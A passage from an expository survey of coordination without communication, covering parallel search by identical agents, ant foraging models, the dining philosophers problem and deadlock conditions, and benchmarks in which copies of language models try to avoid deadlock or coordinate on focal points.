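| Bubeck and Budzinski, without collisions | Yes (Alice and Bob) | Yes | No | Fixed averages | √(T log T) |
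| Bubeck and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Fixed averages | √(T log T) |
| Gan | Yes | No, but a public table | No | Any sequence fixed in advance | √T, times logarithms |

Numbering the players helps a great deal by itself. If there are exactly as many channels as players, player i can take channel i in every round, and the group loses nothing and needs no learning or chance. Devices that come off the same production line and switch on wherever their owners happen to be may have no such numbers. Of these methods, only the two based on Musical Chairs would work for them, with collisions until every player has settled on its own channel.

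## Searchers who cannot divide the ground between them

Two searchers who cover the same ground at different times get no sign that they have done so, unlike radio players, who get a reward of zero when they collide. The searchers therefore never correct the mistake, and the amount of duplicated effort depends entirely on the rule they start with.

Suppose ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, without any messages.

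1. A particular agent misses a particular task with probability 9/10.
2. The picks are independent, so all ten agents miss that task with probability (9/10)^10, or about 0.35.
3. Each task therefore gets at least one agent with probability 0.65, and on average the agents cover 6.5 of the ten tasks.

For all ten picks to differ, the second agent must avoid the one task already picked (probability 9/10), the third must avoid two (8/10), and so on down to 1/10 for the last. The product is 10!/10^10, or about 4 in 10,000.

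If k agents each pick one of M tasks at random, they cover an average share of 1 − (1 − 1/M)^k. When there are as many agents as tasks, the share falls only slightly as the group grows, from 75% for two agents towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Each extra agent adds less coverage than the one before. With ten tasks, 20 agents cover 88% on average, and 30 cover 96%.

### Opening boxes without a plan

A search lasts for many steps, so searchers can do better than a single blind pick. *Parallel exhaustive search without coordination* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) describes an endless row of boxes, in one of which an adversary has hidden a treasure. Each of k identical searchers can open one box per step, and the search ends when any of them finds the treasure. The boxes are in order of importance, so finding a treasure in an early box is more urgent. For example, someone guessing a secret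 key tries short keys first because they are quicker to check. The searchers know k, but they can't exchange messages, and each makes its own random choices.

A lone searcher opens the boxes in order and reaches box x after x steps. Ten numbered searchers could be ten times as fast if number 1 opened boxes 1, 11, 21, number 2 opened boxes 2, 12, 22, and the rest continued the pattern. Without numbers, ten searchers who all start at box 1 and go in order are no faster than one.

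The best rule for searchers who cannot divide the ground between them works in rounds of two steps. In round i, each of the k searchers opens two boxes at random from those it has not yet opened among the first i(k + 1). With ten searchers, the range is 11 boxes in the first round and 22 in the second, so a treasure in box 1,100 first comes within range in round 100.

1. The box comes into range in round 100. By then each searcher has opened 198 boxes, which leaves 902 of the first 1,100.
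2. Each searcher opens the treasure's box in that round with probability 2/902, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 2.2%.
3. The chance per round falls as the range grows. If a box comes into range in round s, the probability that all k searchers have missed it by the end of round t is about (s/t)^(2k/(k−1)).
4. Adding up these probabilities over all rounds gives the average search time, which is about 2ks/(k + 1) rounds. Here that is 182 rounds, or 364 steps.

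Box x comes into range in round x/(k + 1), and each round takes two steps, so the average time is 4kx/(k + 1)² steps. A lone searcher needs x steps. The speed-up is therefore (k + 1)²/(4k), or (k/4)(1 + 1/k)², which is 9/8 for two searchers, 4/3 for three and about 3 for ten. A large group takes about four times as long as it would if it divided the boxes perfectly. About half of that time passes before the treasure's box comes into range, and the searchers take the other half to find it.

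The group only approaches this speed-up as the boxes get more distant, because under any such rule the adversary can find some box, usually an early one, where the group is no faster than a lone searcher. Still, the average time for every box is at most ten steps more than the formula gives.

No other rule has a better speed-up, because each searcher can open at most t boxes in t steps. Its probabilities of having opened each box by then therefore add up to at most t. If it concentrates them on a few boxes, the others do the same and the group duplicates its work, but if it spreads them too widely, it neglects the early boxes. The best compromise can be found by weighting each step of delay at box x in proportion to 1/x², which treats near and distant boxes fairly. The weighted delay is smallest if, after t steps, each searcher has left box x unopened with probability (x/X)^(2/(k−1)) for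 x up to X = t(k + 1)/2, and has opened no boxes beyond X. The algorithm matches these probabilities in the long run, which explains its range of i(k + 1). A rule that did better at all distant boxes would have a smaller weighted delay, which is impossible.

### When the treasure's place is a matter of chance

The searchers lose less if the treasure is equally likely to be in any of M boxes. Each of them should then open the boxes in its own random order. The treasure is equally likely to be at any place in each order, so the first of k searchers to find it takes about M/(k + 1) steps on average. With 1,100 boxes, ten searchers need about 100 steps, compared with 55 for a perfect division and 550 for a lone searcher. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, proved that no rule without coordination does better. Remembering which boxes one has opened helps little,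 since ten searchers who pick at random from all 1,100 boxes every time need about 110 steps.

| Searchers | Speed-up with perfect division | Without coordination, adversary hides the treasure (distant boxes) | Without coordination, all boxes equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 50.5 |

*Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016) covers an intermediate case, in which the treasure is equally likely to be in any box but a delay counts for more if it is in an early one. The best speed-up for k searchers is then k(k + 1)/(3k − 1), or about 3.8 for ten searchers.

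If some boxes are more likely than others to hold the target, and the searchers know only the order of likelihood, they can use the two-step rounds described above. On average, k searchers then need at most 4(1 − 1/(k + 1))² times as long as they would if they divided the boxes perfectly, plus ten steps. For ten searchers the factor is about 3.3. *Parallel Bayesian search with no coordination* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh, 2019) proves that no rule based only on the order achieves a better factor.

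Searchers who know the exact probabilities can do better still, but they shouldn't all go to the most likely box. Korman and Rodeh give an example with two searchers and three boxes, which hold the treasure with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If both searchers open the first box, they find the treasure in the first step half the time. The best rule is for each to open the first box with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, which raises their chance to 63%, compared with 83% if they could divide the two most likely boxes between them.

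### One searcher crashes

A perfect division is fast, but it depends on every searcher doing its share. Suppose again that the treasure is equally likely to be in any of 1,100 boxes, and that ten numbered searchers take 110 boxes each. If number 7 crashes before it starts, nobody opens its boxes. The treasure is in one of them with probability 1/10, in which case the other nine searchers never find it. On the endless row, an adversary could put the treasure in box 7, and the speed-up would fall from ten to zero.

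If the searchers go in random orders instead, the nine survivors need about 110 steps rather than 100, and they don't have to notice the crash or change what they do. Random orders add about 45 steps to an average search without crashes, but they remove the one in ten chance that the search fails completely when a single searcher drops out.

The other rules can be protected in the same way. To withstand up to f crashes, the searchers follow the rule for a group of k − f. Korman and Rodeh point out that any additional survivors can only shorten the search. Ten searchers who prepare for five crashes on the endless row still have a speed-up of at least 1.8. A coordinated group might also be reduced to k − f members, so it can't avoid this part of the loss either.

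A fixed division can also fail even if no searcher crashes, when the searchers disagree slightly about the order of the boxes. Suppose one searcher opens the boxes in odd places on its list and the other opens those in even places on its own list. Neither searcher opens a box that is eighth on the first list and seventh on the second. With random choice, both searchers still have a chance of opening it.

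### Ants that do not know how many they are

*The ANTS Problem* (Feinerman and Korman, 2017) studies searchers who must walk to each place they search, unlike those who can open any box next. Feinerman and Korman had desert ants in mind, which hardly communicate after leaving the nest. In the model, k identical ants start at the nest and walk on an infinite square grid, one edge per step. An adversary puts food at a distance D that the ants don't know.

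A search by k ants for food at distance D takes at least about D + D²/k steps. An ant needs D steps to reach the food. About 2D² points lie within distance D, and even if the ants never overlap, they need a number of steps proportional to D²/k to visit most of them. If the ants wander at random on an endless grid, their average search time is infinite, however close the food is.

Ants that know k can come within a constant factor of the minimum by making repeated trips.

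1. An ant walks to a random point within distance 2^i of the nest.
2. It searches in a spiral around that point for 4 × 4^i/k steps.
3. It returns to the nest and starts again with another value of i. The values run 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on, so the ants keep checking nearby ground while they reach further out.

Once 2^i is larger than D, each spiral covers a share of the area proportional to 1/k. On each trip, an ant has a chance of order 1/k of finding the food, so k ants together have a fixed chance, whatever k is. Their searches overlap a good deal, but this only multiplies the search time by a constant.

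The ants need to know k to decide how long to search in one place. In a small colony, each ant has to search thoroughly because few others will come by, but in a large colony, thorough searching near the nest mostly repeats what others have done, so the ants should move on. Feinerman and Korman proved that ants that know nothing about k lose a factor slightly greater than log k.

To see why, suppose the ants want to stay within a factor Φ(k) of the minimum for every k. In time T, a colony of k ants must cover most of the ground out to a distance of about √(Tk/Φ(k)). Compared with a colony half as large, it must cover an extra ring of about Tk/Φ(k) points, so each ant must spend about T/Φ(k) steps in that ring. An ant that doesn't know k must do this for colonies of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each size has its own ring. All these steps must fit into time T, so the sum 1/Φ(2) + 1/Φ(4) + 1/Φ(8)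 + … must stay bounded. If Φ(k) is log₂ k, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. A loss of order (log k)^(1+ε) is achievable for any ε above zero.

A rough idea of k is enough to avoid this loss. If each ant's estimate is within a factor ρ of the truth, the search takes at most about ρ² times as long. To know k to within a factor of two, an ant needs only the nearest power of two, which five bits can specify for any colony of up to a million. Feinerman and Korman showed that log log k bits, give or take a constant, are both necessary and sufficient.

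Other researchers found ways to do without an estimate. Clementi, d'Amore and colleagues (2020), in *Search via Parallel Lévy Walks on Z^2*, use walks that mix many short runs with a few very long ones, with an exponent that sets how rare the long runs are. Each searcher draws its own exponent at random between 2 and 3, so some stay near the nest while others go far. The search time is within a polylogarithmic factor of the best possible for every group size and distance. Emek, Langner and colleagues (2013), in *Ants*, let searchers exchange very small messages. Their ants take on the order of D + D²/k steps without knowing k, and each has only a fixed amount of memory.

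There is little evidence yet on whether real ants search this efficiently. Feinerman and Korman did not test their model on ants, and the model lets any number of ants occupy the same point. Saar, Gilad and colleagues gave 26 colonies of desert ants, with 45 to 265 workers each, a maze with honey at the end (*The interplay between maze complexity, colony size, learning and memory in ants*, 2017). In complex mazes, larger colonies took longer to find the honey, perhaps because the ants got in each other's way in the narrow passages.

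In *Collective search in ants*, Popp, Dornhaus and colleagues (2024) tracked five colonies of a different species and found no evidence that searching ants avoided their nestmates' chemical footprints, another way they might have divided the ground. The ants walked slightly slower and less straight where others had walked, which would tend to keep them longer on ground the colony had already searched.

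### What numbers would change

If the searchers are numbered, they can start with separate shares and still protect themselves against crashes. Each of the ten searchers first opens its own 110 boxes, then opens all the other boxes in a random order. The table shows the average number of steps when some searchers crash before the start.

| Searchers that crash | Own share only | Random order only | Own share, then the rest at random |
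| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55 | 100 | 55 |
| 1 | 10% chance of never finding the treasure | 110 | 70 |
| 5 | 50% chance of never finding it | 183 | 165 |
| 9 | 90% chance of never finding it | 550 | 550 |

The combined rule is as fast as a perfect division when nobody crashes, and on average it is never slower than random search. So the searchers in the earlier sections lost speed because they had no numbers to tell them apart, not because their methods were robust to crashes. Shared random numbers, which helped the radio players, could not replace these individual numbers, because identical searchers would all use them to pick the same box.

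Numbering the ants would also solve most of their problem. An ant that knows only that it is number 700 can act as if the colony had 700 members. If the ants were numbered from 1 to k, half of them would estimate the colony's size to within a factor of two. Feinerman and Korman's result implies that this half is enough to find the food within a constant factor of the minimum time.

Some duplication is still necessary for certainty. If up to f searchers may fail silently, the group can safely rule out a place only after f + 1 different searchers have visited it. *Search and evacuation with a near majority of faulty agents* (2026) studies routes for 2f + 1 searchers on a line under this condition.

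The duplication is much greater when the agents have to complete a list of tasks and each must know that the list is finished. An agent that is cut off from the others can't learn what they have done, so it has to do everything itself. According to *Randomized Work-Competitive Scheduling for Cooperative Computing on k-partite Task Graphs* (2008), p processors that remain cut off throughout execute on the order of p × t tasks to complete a list of t. Numbering the processors can't reduce this total, but it can postpone the duplication by giving each one a different starting point. Ten processors with 100 tasks can start ten places apart on the list. If they regain contact after ten tasks each, they have finished the list without repeating any.

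## The dining philosophers, on paper and with language models

Searchers can waste each other's time, but none holds something another needs. When agents hold one resource while waiting for another, the whole group can stop permanently. The standard example is a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. According to LMU's *Dining Philosophers*, Tony Hoare later put it into its present form.

Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. They alternate between thinking and eating spaghetti, which takes two forks. Each philosopher can reach only the forks immediately to the left and right, so neighbours can never eat at the same time, and at most two of the five can eat at once. The philosophers don't talk, and all they learn about each other is whether a fork is there.

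Dijkstra (1971), in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, first considers a rule that he calls very naive. A hungry philosopher takes the left fork as soon as it is free, then the right fork as soon as that is free, eats, and puts both down. If the philosophers are numbered from 0 to 4 and each left-hand fork has the same number as its philosopher, philosopher 0 has fork 1 on the right, and so on round to philosopher 4, who has fork 0 on the right. If all five get hungry together, the following can happen.

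1. Philosopher 0 takes fork 0.
2. Philosopher 1 takes fork 1.
3. Philosopher 2 takes fork 2.
4. Philosopher 3 takes fork 3.
5. Philosopher 4 takes fork 4, and no forks are left on the table.
6. Philosopher 0 reaches for fork 1 and waits for philosopher 1 to put it down. Philosophers 1, 2 and 3 wait for forks 2, 3 and 4 in the same way.
7. Philosopher 4 reaches for fork 0 and waits for philosopher 0.

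Nobody puts a fork down before eating, so all five wait forever. The deadlock depends on timing, so it is also a race condition. If philosopher 0 had taken fork 1 before philosopher 1 reached for it, philosopher 0 would have eaten and put both forks back. A program with this flaw can therefore pass many tests before it deadlocks.

### Four conditions for a deadlock

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur.

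- Mutual exclusion: each agent needs sole use of its resources. Two philosophers can't share a fork.
- Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from its holder before the holder has finished.
- Circular wait: each agent in a chain waits for something the next one holds, and the last waits for the first.

Coffman and colleagues also give the example of cars blocking all four corners of a square. Each car occupies a piece of road and can't leave it until the car in front moves.

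Since a deadlock needs all four conditions, removing any one prevents it. Mutual exclusion usually has to stay, because two agents that change the same file at once can corrupt it. Coffman and colleagues describe how to remove each of the other three, using methods suggested by an engineer named Havender.

To remove hold and wait, an agent must request all the resources it needs at once and start only when it has them. A philosopher would pick up both forks together or neither. This can leave resources reserved but idle for a long time. It also allows starvation, since a philosopher whose two neighbours take turns eating may never find both forks free.

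Removing the ban on preemption means that an agent that can't get its next resource must give up those it already has. A philosopher who finds the right fork taken would put the left one down and try again. But five philosophers who act in step can then pick up their left forks, put them down and pick them up again forever, which is a livelock. An agent that can't save half-finished work also loses that work when it gives up its resources.

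Circular wait is often the easiest condition to remove. In LMU's notes, only four philosophers may sit down at a time. If each of the four holds one fork, the fifth fork is free, and at least one of the philosophers beside it is at the table and can eat. This method needs a counter that every philosopher can reach. Taking forks in a fixed order also prevents circular wait and doesn't need a counter.

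### Taking forks in one global order

Suppose all the philosophers know the fork numbers and always take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. No circular wait can then form.

1. Suppose there is a circle of k waiting philosophers. The first holds fork f₁ and waits for f₂, which the second holds. The second waits for f₃, and so on, until the last holds f_k and waits for f₁.
2. Each of them waits for a fork with a higher number than the one in hand, because the rule allows nothing else.
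3. Therefore f₁ < f₂ < … < f_k < f₁, so f₁ is smaller than itself, which is impossible.

The proof works for any number of agents and resources, but agents must know early enough what they will need. An agent that holds fork 3 and then discovers it needs fork 1 must put fork 3 down first.

For the philosophers, the rule changes only what philosopher 4 does. Philosophers 0 to 3 still start with the left fork, but philosopher 4 starts with the right one, fork 0. If philosophers 0 to 3 have each taken a fork, philosopher 4 waits empty-handed and fork 4 stays on the table. Philosopher 3 takes it, eats, and then frees fork 3 for philosopher 2, and so on down to philosopher 0. For a while only one philosopher eats at a time although two could, so a rule that prevents deadlock may still waste capacity.

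The order is a convention, but it relies on numbers that make one philosopher act differently from the rest.

### Coin flips instead of numbers

In *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, Lehmann and Rabin (1981) considered philosophers without numbers. The philosophers all follow the same program and start in the same state. They have no central memory or controller, and only the two philosophers beside a fork can access it. Lehmann and Rabin proved that no deterministic program can rule out deadlock under these conditions.

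Like the identical agents at the two broken pumps, the philosophers keep acting alike as long as they see the same things. In the proof, a scheduler ensures this by letting them act one at a time in order around the table, with one small action each per round. Each philosopher deals with a different fork but finds it in the same condition as the others found theirs, so they all end the round in the same state. If one philosopher ever picked up a second fork, they would all have two by the end of that round. That is impossible with only one fork per person, so nobody ever eats.

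Lehmann and Rabin's solution is to let each hungry philosopher flip a coin.

1. The coin decides whether to start with the left or the right fork.
2. The philosopher waits until that fork is free and takes it.
3. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it too, eats, and puts both down.
4. If it isn't, the philosopher puts the first fork down and flips again.

It helps when two neighbours each start with the fork they don't share. Neither has claimed the fork between them as a first fork, so whoever checks it first will usually find it free and eat. With five coins, such a pair exists unless all five land the same way, which happens one time in 16. The scheduler can still interfere by choosing who moves when, but Lehmann and Rabin show that once such a pair has formed, there is at least an even chance that one of the two soon eats or stops picking up forks. If nobody eats, the philosophers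 keep flipping and new pairs keep forming, so the probability that the group stays stuck forever is zero.

This holds even if an adversarial scheduler has access to every past coin flip, as long as it can't predict future ones. An endless run of unlucky flips is conceivable but has probability zero.

PRISM is a program that checks systems involving chance. Its *Randomised Dining Philosophers* reports a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala on the wait until somebody eats. If every hungry philosopher gets to act at least once per time unit, somebody eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. If nobody does, the same bound applies to the next 13 units, so the average wait is at most 8 × 13 = 104 units. PRISM also confirmed for three and four philosophers that somebody eventually eats with probability 1. The largest model it checked had 18.7 million states.

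Coin flips don't prevent starvation. Lehmann and Rabin prove that a hostile scheduler can, with probability 1, starve all but one of the philosophers. They add a courtesy rule to stop this. Each philosopher signals hunger to both neighbours, and each fork carries a mark showing which of its two users ate last. A philosopher may not pick up a fork as the first of their two if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and the philosopher ate more recently than that neighbour. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability 1. The rule requires some extra memory in each fork, which the neighbours use to pass information to each other.

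The method also depends on the round table. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, show that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms can fail when forks connect philosophers in other patterns. In their alternative, the philosophers assign random priorities to the forks, which creates an order without prior agreement.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses copies of one language model to play all the philosophers. At each step, every philosopher chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. In the main test, all five choose at the same time, without seeing what the others are choosing. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. Once a philosopher has held both forks for one step, it counts as having eaten, and the program puts its forks back.

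The standard prompt describes the puzzle, including the danger of deadlock, and lists three goals for the philosophers: avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible between them, and share the meals fairly. An episode lasts 30 steps, but if every philosopher holds exactly one fork, the program records a deadlock and stops early, although the philosophers could still release their forks. This makes the test stricter than the original puzzle. Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers would fail it at the first step one time in 16, when all five coin flips match, even though they would put the forks down next.

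GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 each played 20 episodes per condition. Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a program that moves at random each played 30. The last column gives results for a version in which the philosophers take turns and see what the others have done.

| Player | Deadlocks, moving together | Meals per step, moving together | Deadlocks, taking turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
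| Random moves | 13.3% | 0.303 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 | 0% |

Random moves led to deadlocks less often than any of the models did. The difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance, since GPT-5.2 had 5 deadlocks in 20 episodes and random moves had 4 in 30, but the difference from Gemini is far too large to be chance.

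Three of the models got more meals per step than the random program. But that measure makes players that deadlock look better than they are, because DPBench divides an episode's meals by the number of steps it lasted. If the philosophers eat four meals and deadlock at step 8, they score 0.5, the same as if they had eaten 15 meals in 30 steps.

One transcript shows how reasoning can do worse than chance. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each saw two free forks and decided to follow a consistent order by taking the right fork first. They evidently knew the idea of ordering, but the proof needs a single order for the whole table. Each copy applied the idea to its own right hand instead, and the episode ended in deadlock.

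Unlike Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers, these could break the symmetry by using their own names, which their prompts give, or the partial randomness in how language models choose words. The models usually made too little use of either.

### What changed the result

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. In all of these results, the philosophers moved at the same time. The unchanged test, the single message round and the ten-philosopher table had 30 episodes each, and the other conditions had 20.

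| Condition | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt, five philosophers | 90% | 0.146 |
| Rules only, with no stated goal | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One message round | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three message rounds | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five message rounds | 5% | 0.532 |
| Prompt to think about the others | 5% | 0.585 |
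| Prompt to wait at random | 0% | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a grab-order rule | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers | 10% | 1.111 |

The large differences are not due to chance. With no deadlocks in 20 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 16%, but that is far below 90%. The small differences mean very little. Five message rounds did worse than three, and one did better than none, by a single episode in each case.

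The difference between one round and three probably comes from timing as much as from the amount of talk. In the one-round version, a philosopher sends its message together with its move, so its neighbours read the plan only after the philosopher has acted on it. In the longer versions, everyone discusses the next move before anyone makes it. Late messages gave little help to the other models either. Llama's deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%. In the paper's February version, GPT-5.2's rose from 25% to 65%, Claude's rose from 55% to 60%, and Grok's fell from 70% to 60%. GPT-5.2's stated intentions matched its actions only 29% of the time with five philosophers.

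Every message in these tests arrived. A three-round discussion among five philosophers, with every message going to two neighbours, would involve 30 deliveries. If each delivery had a one in ten chance of failing, all 30 would succeed only about 4% of the time. Nobody has measured whether Gemini would still avoid deadlock if messages were lost. The prompts that worked without any messages would not be affected.

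Philosophers prompted to think about the others are asked to predict what their neighbours will do, but they are also advised to wait if everyone is likely to grab at once. Prediction alone may therefore not explain the prompt's success. If all five made the same prediction and followed the advice, they would all wait, so some difference between them must have led at least one to act.

The effect of a larger table is harder to explain. Ten philosophers are less likely than five to all make the same choice, and if each picked a side by coin flip, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512. But Gemini's philosophers didn't choose by coin flip. If a single simultaneous grab settled each episode, and each philosopher independently made the more common choice with the same probability at both table sizes, a 90% deadlock rate with five would imply about 81% with ten. The observed rate with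 ten was 10%, which suggests that five philosophers often needed several tries to deadlock, or that the model behaves differently when the prompt mentions ten.

### The best rule starved two philosophers

The grab-order prompt tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. With the fork numbers used above, this means every philosopher takes its two forks in the sequence set by a single global order, 1, 3, 0, 2, 4. The proof therefore applies, and deadlock is impossible as long as the model follows the rule.

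It produced 0.733 meals per step, more than any other change at a table of five, and the result was identical in all 20 episodes. Anyone can replay the episode by hand from the published rules. Philosophers 0 and 1 both want fork 1 first, and philosopher 0 wins every tie because it has the lower number. Philosopher 2 beats philosopher 3 to fork 3 in the same way. Philosopher 4 shares fork 0 with philosopher 0, and the two alternate. After 30 steps, philosopher 2 has eaten ten times, philosophers 0 and 4 have eaten six times each, and philosophers 1 and 3 have not eaten.

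That makes 22 meals, or 0.733 per step. The fairness score is 0.409 on DPBench's scale, where 1 means equal shares, and this exactly matches the paper. The condition with the most meals therefore starved two of the five philosophers in every episode. The order guarantees that somebody can always eat, and DPBench's tie-break decided who. A courtesy rule like Lehmann and Rabin's is meant to prevent this starvation. The prompt with no stated goal scored a perfect 1 because nobody ate, so a high fairness score can be misleading too.

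Random waiting, in which every philosopher is prompted to sometimes wait one or two turns instead of grabbing a fork at once, especially early on, also prevented deadlock. It achieved 0.275 meals per step, slightly fewer than random moves did.

Part of the reason is that waiting takes time. A meal needs at least three steps, two to take the forks and one to eat, so one or two idle steps would lengthen it to four or five and cut the number of meals by between a quarter and two fifths. The number was actually 62% lower than with the grab-order rule, so the philosophers probably waited more than the prompt suggested, or still interfered with each other when they acted. As with backoff on a radio channel, the random delay separates the agents but leaves some capacity unused.

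### Protocol or model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari's conclusion changed between versions. The February 2026 version was subtitled *Large Language Models Struggle with Simultaneous Coordination*, and its abstract reported deadlock rates above 95% under some conditions, which came from GPT-5.2 at a table of three philosophers. The revised paper drops the three-philosopher table because random moves deadlock there about 60% of the time and the test doesn't separate good strategies from bad. The February version had no random player for comparison. It also concluded that communication does not solve the problem, but the results with three and five rounds contradict this, at least for Gemini.

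The revised version's subtitle includes the phrase *Structural Determinants*, and the PyPI page for the test, *DPBench*, describes it as a way to see what changes for a single model when the protocol changes. A reader could easily conclude that the protocol decides the outcome and the model hardly matters.

Good evidence supports the first half of that claim. The same model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when it could discuss moves in advance, had a rule for the forks, or took turns. No change of model in the main test made as large a difference.

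Under one unchanged protocol, the models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%. Turn-taking eliminated deadlocks for GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini but left Claude at 60% and Grok at 25%, even though it looks like the safest protocol. Claude spent about 36% of its turns waiting, compared with about 11% for Gemini, and its episodes often stalled. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count those stalls as deadlocks, but they are closer to the "After you"-"After you" blocking that Dijkstra wanted to rule out, since the philosophers could have eaten if they had reached for the forks.

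The detailed changes were also tried almost entirely on Gemini, so the results may not hold for other models. Several of the changes are advice in a prompt, which works only if the model follows it. The identical grab-order episodes suggest that Gemini followed that rule almost perfectly, but Claude might have decided to wait instead.

### Newer models taking turns

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, offers some evidence on later models. They ran 30 episodes per model with five philosophers who took turns in a shuffled order. Each philosopher had five turns. Eating was a separate action, so a meal took three turns and nobody could eat twice.

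| Model | Deadlocks | Average meals per episode (at most 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.5 |

The prompt in this study numbered the forks, so any philosopher could have taken the lower-numbered fork first. GPT-5.4 still got stuck in 16 of its 30 episodes, and Claude in 3. The results don't measure progress since DPBench, because the actions, prompts and episode lengths all differ, and the study has no random player. But they again show that models can behave very differently under the same protocol.

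Mistral-Small's philosophers avoided most deadlocks but never ate. The study still scored them 0.827, close to Claude's 0.866, because an episode without a deadlock earns a full point even if no philosopher eats. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on this score, its deadlock rate was 90% afterwards and its average fell to 0.2 meals per episode. This was a single short training run, and the change in score was well within what chance could produce, so it doesn't show that training can't help. A score that required meals would at least have rewarded the goal of the task, which is for the philosophers to eat.

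## Copies of one language model choosing among several targets

In the dining philosophers problem, each philosopher needs two particular forks. The problem is simpler when any agent can take any target and the agents only have to avoid taking the same one. Grenager, Powers and Shoham (2002) defined the general form of this simpler problem in *Dispersion Games*. In a dispersion game, any number of agents each choose one of several actions, and they prefer to be spread as widely as possible over those actions. Computers sharing a workload and robots dividing up team roles both face this problem. It is especially difficult for copies of one language model that must choose at the same moment without communicating.

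### Meeting and parting

Suppose two copies of a program each choose target A or target B, and they succeed only if they choose differently. Deterministic copies given the same input always choose the same target, but if each copy flips its own fair coin, they choose differently half the time. No shared rule does better in a single try, because copies that each independently choose A with probability p choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2.

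Now suppose the copies have to choose the same target. They do so with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 if they always choose A and 1/2 if they toss fair coins. With K targets, two copies that choose independently with the same probabilities p₁, …, p_K choose the same target with probability p₁² + … + p_K² and different targets otherwise. Any change to these shared probabilities that makes the copies more likely to choose the same target therefore makes them less likely to choose different ones by the same amount.

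The sum of the squared choice probabilities is smallest, at 1/K, when all K targets are equally likely. Two copies choosing independently among eight targets therefore pick different ones with probability at most 7/8.

Agents that get several rounds can do better. Alpern and Reyniers show in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem* that indistinguishable agents can spread out gradually without communicating, much as the radio players do in Musical Chairs. If two agents each toss a fair coin every round to choose between two targets, they need two rounds on average to land on different ones.

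### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often meet without communicating by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. If two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize for matching, random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. One question, for example, had five times of the week as its options. They asked the models either to pick any option, to guess a partner's choice, or to coordinate with the partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 on average.

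| Experiment and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed only slightly more often than chance when they simply picked an option, and much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models agreed nearly as often when they weren't trying to coordinate as when they were. Most of their agreement therefore seems to come from habit, and the same habit would make them collide when they needed to choose different targets.

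The habit is also unreliable when agents need to choose the same target. Models from one family agreed more than models from different families, and longer reasoning didn't improve agreement. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the order varied between runs. More shared context sometimes helped. On the question about times of the week, people in Nottingham mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt said that both partners were from Nottingham, the models almost always chose Saturday night too.

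### Labels without an agreed meaning

Focal points depend on labels that mean the same thing to everyone. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask what agents can do if their designers work separately and cannot count on such labels. Two strangers face ten levers, and each gets 1 point if both pull the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they can only choose at random, and each averages 0.1 points.

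Suppose one of the ten levers now gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. If the strangers each aim for a reward of 1, they have to choose among nine identical levers, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the best choice because it is the only one they can both identify, so they can both pull it and get 0.9 every time.

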